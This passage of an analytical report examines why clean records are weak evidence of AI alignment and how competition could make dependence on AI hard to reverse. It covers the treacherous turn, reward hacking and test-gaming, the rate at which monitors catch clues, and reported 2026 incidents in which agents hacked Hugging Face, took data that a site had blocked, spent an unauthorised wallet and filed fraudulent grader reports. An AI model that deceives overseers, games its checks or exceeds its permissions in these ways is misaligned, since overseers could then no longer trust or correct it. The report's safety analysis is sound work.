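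No operator could react fast enough to steer a plasma, so manual skill wouldn't save Sahai's fusion plant. Bainbridge thought that systems that can fail within seconds need reliable automatic protection, and that engineers shouldn't build a plant if they can't provide it and failure would be unacceptable. Even with that protection, people would have to find out why the plant had shut down and decide whether to restart it. If it ran perfectly for 30 years, its engineers would have had no real fault to practise on, and its owners would have 30 years of good results as a reason to cut the training budget.

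## Why good results say little about an AI system's aims

Thirty good years at the fusion plant would be strong evidence that the design works. They would be much weaker evidence about the AI system that produced it, or about what that system would do if people let it run the whole power grid. The argument is short:

1. An AI system that shares its users' aims does useful work.
2. A misaligned system that benefits from people's trust also does useful work.
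3. So useful work hardly helps anyone tell the two systems apart.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most dramatic version in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it the "treacherous turn". An AI that is too weak to overcome human opposition has a reason to cooperate, because people would retrain or shut down a system that showed aims they opposed. It loses that reason once nobody can stop it. Bostrom imagined years in which smarter systems caused fewer accidents, so that people came to treat intelligence itself as a sign of safety. Christiano's influence-seeking systems and Agent-4 in *AI 2027* follow the same pattern.

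The argument holds even if the system has no malice or plan, as long as training rewards what evaluators can see. Suppose a company trains a research system on 1,000 tasks, but its graders can properly check only 900 of them. One version of the system works honestly on every task. Another works honestly on the 900 and invents convincing results for the other 100. Both get the same score, so training doesn't favour the honest version, and if inventing results is easier than finding them, the dishonest one may even do better.

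The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that something similar led OpenAI's agents to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes his explanation that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is misaligned and hiding it. An aligned system has a 99% chance of producing years of good results. A misaligned one has a 95% chance of doing the same, because it needs people's trust.

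Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 are sound, and 891 of those end up with a clean record. The other 100 are misaligned, and 95 of those have a clean record too. So 95 of the 986 systems with clean records are misaligned, which means years of good results have lowered the estimated chance of misalignment only from 10% to 9.6%.

People would learn much more from a bad result. Nine of the sound systems and five of the misaligned ones fail at some point, so a system that fails has a 36% chance of being misaligned.

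Waiting longer doesn't help much either. A system that behaved well in the first period because it needed trust will behave well in the second for the same reason, so later periods add very little evidence. If each period were instead an independent test with the same odds, ten periods of good results would bring the estimate down to 6.9%.

All of this depends on the 95%, which nobody has measured. The table changes only that number.

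| Chance that a misaligned system keeps a clean record | Chance that a system with a clean record is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 95% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

A clean record is excellent evidence of alignment if misaligned systems are clumsy, but some may be clumsy and others patient. Suppose half of the 100 misaligned systems have a 10% chance of keeping a clean record and the other half have a 99% chance. The estimated share of misaligned systems among those with clean records falls to 5.8%, but nine in ten of the misaligned systems that remain are the patient kind, and more good results will rule out very few of them.

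Evaluators do treat clean records as evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit dangerous sabotage, and was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable if the model was poor at hiding its aims, as in the lower rows of the table.

The argument also gives no reason to start at 10%. Someone who starts at 0.1% will still be at about 0.1% after the good years. So two people who disagree about how often training produces misaligned systems can watch the same system work well for a decade and still disagree.

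### Do today's systems have long-term aims?

A treacherous turn requires an aim that outlasts the task. A chatbot normally starts each conversation afresh, and most agents finish their work within hours or days. Much of the misbehaviour OpenAI has reported looks like an agent pursuing its assigned task too aggressively. In one case, a "highly persistent" agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. The agent had no permission to take the data, but nothing in Forlini's account suggests that it was building trust to use later.

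A system could behave consistently without a memory. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. If those weights lead one copy to behave well when people are watching, they will tend to lead the other copies to do the same, even if the copies never communicate. This shows only that a long-term aim is possible, and there is little evidence that present systems have one.

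An AI system without long-term aims would not make a treacherous turn, but its good results would still be poor evidence of what it aims for. A system that pursues only a high score on today's task has a reason to fake whatever nobody will check, and its output will look fine. In most jobs this would lead to bad work rather than a seizure of power, but it would be more serious if the job were testing the safety of the next AI system.

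### Could they hide it every time?

Present systems are not very good at concealing misbehavior. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that the agents in recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in activity logs and in their written reasoning, which a model produces before it acts. In June, for example, an OpenAI model in a test spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. Its written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission and the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

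The volume of AI work also makes it hard for a model to hide its aims perfectly. Suppose copies of a model do a million jobs a week and one job in 10,000 contains a clue to a hidden aim, which makes 100 clues a week. If reviewers have a 1% chance of catching each clue, their chance of missing every clue is more than a third in a given week but only about 2% over a month. If the model is more careful and leaves one clue per million jobs, the same reviewers will take about two years, on average, to catch one.

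There are signs that models' reasoning is becoming harder to follow. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who want to check how these models reach their answers can therefore learn less from what the models write, though neither finding means that the models are hiding anything.

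Tests for misalignment have a related problem. If a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour shows only how it acts in tests. This problem was central to METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in the March review. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

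### The sceptics' case

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a badly misaligned system would fail in minor uses before anyone trusted it with major ones. The events of 2026 allow a better version of that argument. Models improve gradually, so before anyone builds a system that hides its aims perfectly, there should be many that hide them badly. Developers run each model millions of times and would see the bad attempts. In 2026 they did see misbehaviour and responded to it. OpenAI tightened its security, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety. On this view, the patient deceiver exists only in thought experiments, and real systems belong near the bottom of the table, where a clean record is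 good evidence about a system's aims.

A good record is weaker evidence of an AI system's aims than of a person's. A swindler also behaves well until the money is within reach, but employers are mostly right to trust staff with good records because they know a lot about people in general, including roughly how rare swindlers are. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI systems. A single AI system could also run the accounts of a million companies at the same time, which no dishonest accountant can do.

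The sceptics are probably right about most systems so far. Their argument is weaker as a forecast, because developers correct the failures they can see. Retraining a model after an incident may remove the aim that caused it, or may only teach the model to avoid that kind of incident, and the failures stop in either case. A clean record after many such corrections is weaker evidence of good aims than the same record from a model that never needed them.

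Small failures also don't reveal aims by themselves. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer may be pursuing something its developers never wanted, or it may have been following instructions in a badly configured test. According to a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own incidents came from misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, then later backed away from that explanation. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. If a developer can change its mind about what an incident means, outsiders can hardly expect a series of them to show what a system's aims are.

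### Nineteen published cases

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. These cases show that OpenAI catches some failures, but not what share it catches, because nobody knows how many there were in total.

OpenAI was also slow to find many of the incidents. Most happened in May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. In mid-October it published four from June, three of which it had learned of only in August or September. The agents' known record in July was therefore cleaner than their true one. Detection can be much faster. In another case, which Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

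AI does some of the checking. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, without consistently flagging what it had done. In the 6 October case, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings. Correlated errors between AI authors and AI checkers are therefore only part of the problem.

The count will also be hard to interpret in future. Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the company issued its first reports under a new disclosure framework in September. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring, so if it publishes 40 cases next year, its agents may have become worse or its monitoring may have improved. Similarly, a company that publishes no cases may have very well-behaved agents or may not be looking for incidents.

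Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Joe Benton, an informed critic who left Anthropic's safety team in August and was about to join METR, thinks this is partly luck (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). A safeguard can also fail for a long time without causing such an incident. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. The gap was an ordinary lapse and did not involve a scheming AI.

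### Safe because they can't

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. In METR's review of that claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

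The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither.

METR's reason matters because the safety that comes from limited ability shrinks as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned model of its ability has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.1%. If its successor is just as likely to be misaligned, but a misaligned version would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk rises fiftyfold to 5%, while users notice only that the new model does better work.

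The official ratings have moved in that direction, though not nearly as far. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk from that summer's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low".

METR has also relied on models' limited ability in judging a related risk, that AI takes over research and development and speeds it up dangerously. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's "very low" rating for Opus 4.6, but only because later evidence indicated that the model couldn't do such research by itself. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but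 found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A company that relies on its models' limits has to measure them, and this is getting harder. According to the same security blogger, models now score so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability that the tests can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much safety depends on its models being either well aligned or limited in ability. The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were severely misaligned across the board and nobody knew. It considers such misalignment very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models. Those models' clean record is fair evidence as long as the new model resembles them. The company acknowledges that its case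 is limited because abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, and because models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### Looking inside

The argument from useful work might not apply to evidence that doesn't come from behaviour. Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a neural network. If they could read a system's aims from that activity, its behaviour would matter much less as evidence.

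Researchers can't yet reliably work out an AI system's aims from its internal activity. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully explain how models work, which had proved difficult, towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. The team was having more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

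Even a modest monitoring tool could give better evidence of a system's aims than years of good results. If a monitor flagged 90 of the 100 misaligned systems in the earlier example of 1,000, and wrongly flagged 45 of the 900 sound ones, a system that passed would have a 1.2% chance of being misaligned, compared with 9.6% for one that had merely worked well for years. It is hard to know, however, whether the monitor really catches 90 in 100. Researchers can test it on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, but a model that learned to hide its aims by itself might look different inside. They can't include such a model in the test until they have found it some other way.

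## How competition could make dependence hard to reverse

Suppose a better monitor detected that a widely used AI system was misaligned. Users would have to stop relying on the system, but each would have a reason to wait for others to stop first. A company that gave up its AI for a year while its rivals kept theirs might not survive that long. Governments would similarly worry about falling behind other countries.

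*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of competitive pressure could cause people to lose control even if no AI system deceives anyone or seeks power. Every system could do exactly what its user asked while people as a whole lose their influence.

### Why institutions need people

People steer economies and governments both deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because institutions can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and wages and other pay have stayed near 60% for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools. If it needs willing soldiers, it has a reason to grant political rights, and those soldiers can also refuse orders.

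AI could remove this need if it could do nearly all the work people do. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources instead of their citizens' taxes. Such governments have less need to listen to their citizens, and the same could be true of a government funded by the profits of AI.

Competition makes it hard for people to refuse to rely on AI. If AI makes faster and better decisions, a firm that insists on close human oversight loses customers to one that doesn't. Firms that employ people also face payroll taxes, safety rules and minimum wages, few of which apply to AI. Once students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer train for it, so employers have fewer people to hire instead of AI.

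The state can restrain companies and the public can restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also work against people. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise use their profits to win favourable laws that would further increase those profits.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. Growth and new technology could hide this for a long time. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. The first outcome could lead to the second, since people without influence have no way to defend their share of resources.

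### A laboratory, an engineering firm and a state

Kulveit and colleagues mention research as another area where their argument should apply, but they don't develop it. In a hypothetical country, half of the laboratories insist that a person understand each result before anyone builds on it. The other half skip this step and get 20% more results from each dollar. If funders divide each year's money in proportion to the previous year's results, the careful laboratories' share of funding falls from 50% to 14% in ten years and to 2.5% in twenty, even if no director changes their mind.

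Funders could prevent it by paying for understanding as well as results. But they would need reviewers who can tell whether somebody understands a result, and such reviewers train in the careful laboratories. The change becomes harder the longer funders wait.

Laboratories that run on AI also lose the check that scientists provide when they object to a project or leave it. This check was never strong. Of the scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, only Joseph Rotblat is known to have left for reasons of conscience.

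At an engineering firm, the pressure comes from clients. Two firms bid to design a bridge, and both use AI. One has its engineers work through every important calculation, which adds six weeks and \$200,000. The drawings look the same, so the client takes the cheaper bid. The winning firm keeps the savings, while the people who will drive over the bridge bear most of the risk. If the careful firm stops checking calculations to compete, its engineers lose practice, and once enough of them have retired, it can't go back to checking even if a client offers to pay.

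A state faces both kinds of pressure. In the economy that Restrepo describes, wages might make up 1% of national income. A 40% tax on wages would then raise only 0.4% of national income, so the government would have to rely on taxes from AI companies and their owners. It would have much more to lose from offending those companies than from offending voters. If AI also did the work of the police and the army, there would be no officers or soldiers left to refuse an order. A government that foresaw all this might still automate because a rival state was doing so.

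The government could tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income. That would deal with poverty, but people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people could rely on the payments only as long as they could trust the government.

### RAND's model of who decides

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research institute RAND, express a similar worry mathematically in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its agreement settles a choice, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Their three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

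An electricity company's safety board illustrates why membership matters. The board has five seats and decides by majority, so any three members can settle a question. There are ten such minimal coalitions, and the table shows who is in them as AI systems take over the seats.

| Seats held by AI | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
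| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI system gets one of the five seats but belongs to six of the ten possible three-member majorities. With two AI systems on the board, people can still settle any question themselves, but only if all three agree. Once AI systems hold three seats, people can settle nothing without the agreement of at least one of them. Each replacement looks much like the one before, so the board could give up the third seat without much discussion.

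Moon and Boudreaux think AI erodes human agency in three ways. Replacing board members combines two of them, because fewer people take part in decisions and AI systems gain the power to make them. The third is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people see. If an AI system shows an all-human board only three of 200 possible repairs, the top row of the table still describes the voting, but the board will never choose any of the other 197. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know what they had missed.

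The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Nothing can happen without that group, and it needs nobody else. The group could be AI systems or a few powerful people, like the committee in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Read literally, the definition also fits a jury that must be unanimous, since its only minimal coalition is the whole jury. So the end state is alarming only if the coalition is small or leaves people out.

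Moon and Boudreaux want governments to consider setting a minimum number of people for high-stakes decisions in areas such as military operations and critical infrastructure. A minimum would help little if those people approved whatever the AI recommended, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment tended to do. Moon and Boudreaux also advise organisations to measure whether they could restore human decision-making, which takes expertise, institutional knowledge and working procedures for deliberation. The electricity company could ask whether five people could run the next safety meeting by themselves, whether they would know where to find the data, and whether the staff could carry out their decisions.

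People can use the model to describe the erosion, but it doesn't show that the erosion will happen. Whether it does depends on how much influence people keep from other sources.

### Owners, voters and regulators

People who no longer work could still own the AI companies, which would entitle them to the profits and let them dismiss the managers. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership, government payments or a basic income could keep people well off, but expect them to take less part in economic decisions. Someone whose savings are in an index fund already owns a small part of hundreds of companies and decides almost nothing about any of them. Large shareholders do have power, and they would keep it if AI systems reliably obeyed their owners. Everyone else would then be in more danger from those few shareholders than from the AI systems.

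People could also vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less as politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Pensioners are a difficult case for the theory, since they do little paid work but rich democracies still spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. However, an election result has force because officials, judges and soldiers act on it, and at present they are all people. Pensioners' success therefore doesn't show what a vote would be worth if AI systems did those jobs.

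Norway is another awkward case, because it has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries. It was already a stable democracy when companies found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they come first. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so the government has continued to depend on them.

Regulation may be the best answer to the argument from competition. Large airliners still carry two pilots because the rules require it, so no airline can undercut its rivals by flying with one. In many places, a licensed engineer has to approve the design of a bridge. If the law also required that engineer to check the AI's main calculations, both bids in the earlier example would include the six weeks of checking, and the careful firm would not be at a disadvantage.

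Rules that require a person in a process work less well across borders, because a country can attract business by relaxing them. They can also become formalities over time. And a regulator can only apply them to processes it knows about, which are hard to discover when an AI company uses its best models in private.

Other critics think the theory is too optimistic about today's institutions. Kulveit and colleagues describe these institutions as "fairly aligned" with what people want, and treat the decline of human influence as something AI would cause. The critics argue that schools, news media and governments were already serving the public poorly, so people may be unable to notice a loss of influence or organise against it. They cite a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002, which found that ordinary citizens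 had little independent influence on the outcomes. Official surveys also found that the share of American adults with the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023.

The evidence on influence is less clear than it sounds. Other political scientists re-examined the same policy questions and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often.

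Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate the criticism in a footnote. They claim only that some mechanisms keep institutions partly in line with what people want and that AI threatens those mechanisms, not that institutions are just or satisfy people completely. This narrower claim is enough to argue that AI would reduce people's influence, but not that the reduction would be large. If people's work gives them little influence today, AI can't take much of it away, although people would also be less able to resist the loss.

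Historical examples are another reason to doubt that being needed is enough to give people influence. Plantation owners in the American South needed the labour of enslaved people and used violence to get it. Workers gained influence where they could also withhold their labour, organise or vote. If people's influence depends mainly on those rights, they could keep much of it after losing their economic importance, provided somebody still enforced the rights.

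### Trying to slow down

AI companies tried several times in 2026 to slow down, which offers some evidence of how competition affects people who want to be careful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by pressing on, whatever the others do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, so a company can stop, at least briefly, after an alarming enough incident.

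Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, was not satisfied with temporary pauses. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. Anthropic had said that a pause would hold only if the leading companies joined in and could show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company meant it and thought its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

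On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued all four companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the leaders had illegally agreed to restrain competition, which would make subscriptions worth less. The complaint also cites as evidence a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

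The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Antitrust law exists for good reason, since companies that agree to produce less can charge more, and a safety agreement could be a cover for that. But an agreement is also the usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma. The remaining option is government action, and Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Altman said the companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin.

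Anthropic then unilaterally slowed one part of its work. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

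Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, much less than six weeks. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Most of the progress continued because Anthropic's researchers kept working, with help from the models they already had.

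The figure comes from a model of AI progress built by people who want a much longer slowdown, and nobody can check the figure directly. It also doesn't account for what Anthropic did with the time. If the company spent six weeks on security and lost three days of progress, the trade was worthwhile.

Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the whole industry would delay it by about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers lose little by waiting because the model they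 already have is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

Competition also limits how far Amodei is willing to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because he says authoritarian states must not build it first. Kulveit and colleagues expect this reasoning from someone who would like to slow down but has rivals. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible, but even they would resume it if talks with China failed and China seemed determined to race.

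Amodei also describes a way competition can help, a "race to the top" in which people choose to work at a company because of its safety practices and the companies they turned down then copy those practices. When candidates choose Anthropic for this reason, he asks them to tell the other companies why. He says the other companies almost always adopt the practices once a few people have done this. He is praising his own company's strategy, but the mechanism is believable for practices that require little sacrifice and attract good staff. A company is less likely to copy a practice that would make it lose its lead.

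None of these episodes tested whether anyone could reverse a dependence on AI. The companies postponed new models or paused training, which is much easier than giving up systems they already rely on. Anthropic kept using the systems that write most of its code.

### Too many jobs for too few people

The mathematician Po-Shen Loh expects events to force AI to slow down. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) starts from the axiom that people should help humanity flourish and the observation that no species has ever handed control of its future to a much less capable one. Loh concludes that people can't count on more capable AI systems to leave them in charge, so they have to direct their future themselves. That requires an expert wherever AI controls something important, from banking to drinking water.

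As AI spreads, such points multiply, and Loh concludes that there will be more skilled jobs than experts to fill them. Points without an expert will fail, and companies will then either slow AI down to the pace of the people overseeing it or suffer disasters until they are forced to.

The observation about species is weak evidence, because only one species has ever had that choice. The argument about jobs doesn't depend on it, but does require that failures come soon, can be traced to the missing expert, and hurt whoever saved money by not hiring one. Banks would probably meet these conditions, because they quickly notice missing money. Where a fault takes ten years to appear, or harms people outside the company, a company that hires no expert can outcompete one that does for a long time.

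Loh may also be right about how many experts the world needs but overestimate how many will be hired, because somebody has to pay them. Regulators could increase hiring by requiring an expert at each important point, as they do in the cockpit, and insurers could refuse to cover systems that have no experts. Without such pressure, the shortage of experts that Loh describes could exist alongside the fall in hiring that young workers have already seen.

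### Costly to undo, or impossible

People can depend almost totally on something without losing control of it. A rich country that went without electricity for a year would lose running water, refrigeration, most of its hospitals and its payment systems, and a great many people would die. But people can change almost everything about how they make and use electricity. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 without causing blackouts. When almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, operators restored nearly all of it by the next morning.

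Writing for RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of human agency to AI might be permanent. AI systems that held power would have to agree to give it back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI from thousands of organisations would be complicated and expensive.

Only the third reason, high cost, applies to electricity. A power station can't refuse to be shut down, and many thousands of engineers know how to run a grid. High costs make people slow to undo a dependence, but they can still do it gradually, or when the reason is good enough. Lost skills are worse, because relearning them may take longer than an emergency allows. If AI systems had the power to refuse, even skilled people with plenty of money might not be able to undo the dependence.

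A country's dependence could therefore go from hard to undo to impossible to undo, even if it used no more AI than before. This might happen just because the last people who could run things by hand retired. Grid operators guard against this by planning for a complete blackout. They know which power stations can start without outside electricity, which lines to connect first, and who will be on duty. A country that ran its hospitals, tax office and power grid on AI would need a similar plan for each, and people who had practised it.

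## Which measurements could tell the two futures apart

Grid operators rehearse for blackouts because years of steady power don't show whether they could restart the grid. People who depend on AI face the same problem. A sceptic could therefore object that if a hidden loss of control leaves growth, discoveries and daily life just as they would be in a renaissance, no observation could count against the claim that it has happened. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that such a claim isn't scientific, and many people would call it empty.

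Intervening can reveal a loss of control that doesn't show up in the usual signs of success. Suppose the operators of Sahai's fusion plant order it to run at half power for a week, and an inspector secretly introduces a fault in the control software for the engineers to find. If people are still in control, the plant will reduce its power and the engineers will find the fault, or at least know how to look for it. If they aren't, at least one of these responses will fail, even though the plant has supplied the same electricity all along.

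A misaligned system might detect that such a test is a drill and obey the order to gain people's trust. It has less opportunity to cheat in a test of people, such as whether an engineer can find a planted fault without AI. But no passed test can reassure someone who treats every pass as proof of better concealment. Both those who fear a hidden loss of control and those who expect a renaissance should therefore state in advance which results would change their minds.

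An indicator helps distinguish the two futures only if some of its values are more likely in one than in the other. Suppose 4% growth in a given year has a 30% chance in either future. Someone who thought a hidden loss of control was 10% likely would still think so after seeing that growth, however accurately it was measured. If 4% growth were three times as likely under a hidden loss of control as in a renaissance, their estimate would rise to 25%.

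### Why the usual figures fail

GDP may rise too late to serve as a warning. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected to using growth in this way because AI might take over before growth accelerates. In his later scenario, *AI 2027*, GDP grows very fast before control is lost, but people probably have their last chance to keep control in the same month, so the growth gives little warning. In the figures for 2026, Anthropic's AI research has roughly doubled its pace while national productivity has grown at an ordinary rate, which shows that AI research can speed up without the wider economy doing so.

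Once fast growth arrives, it doesn't help tell the two futures apart either, because we would expect it in both. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that an economy can produce more goods and services while people lose health, social trust or the ability to direct their own lives. Ruan would keep GDP as a partial signal, which seems right because a collapse in output would still be informative.

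Counts of discoveries also can't tell the two futures apart. In six months, AI helped resolve 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, and it could have done so whether or not anyone could correct the AI.

Adoption figures don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more control from uses that take it away. Suppose AI writes 90% of the code at two companies. At one, engineers can explain the important parts and go back to last month's version if something breaks. At the other, a smaller team of engineers approves whatever the AI writes. A survey of AI use would give both companies the same score, and investors might prefer the second because its payroll is lower.

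A low incident count is ambiguous too, since it can mean that AI systems behave well, that they hide their misbehaviour, or that nobody is looking for it.

### How much AI work gets an independent check

A better indicator is the share of AI work that someone checks by a method that doesn't repeat the AI's mistakes. In a renaissance, this share might drop for trivial work but would stay high where mistakes have serious consequences. In a hidden loss of control, it would drop for high-stakes work too, while output kept rising.

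Anyone can measure part of this for open-source software, because programmers review each other's changes in public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor.

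Accounts that submit changes in bulk got much less review. By the second quarter of 2026, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these changes, down from about 50% in early 2024. Among projects that were active throughout, the figure was about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts only by the number of changes they submitted, so not all of them use AI.

The share of changes reviewed held steady at 80%, but it could do so even if reviews became less thorough. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes with signs of it. Reviewers may have been working as hard as before, since the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. The code may also have needed fewer comments.

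A company could easily raise its share by rewarding quick approvals, or by counting reviews from an AI system that tends to make the same mistakes as the author. Outsiders can't check for this, because companies keep their review records private. Mathematics is easier to track. Anyone could see that 42% to 45% of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with formal proofs.

### Whether people can explain the results

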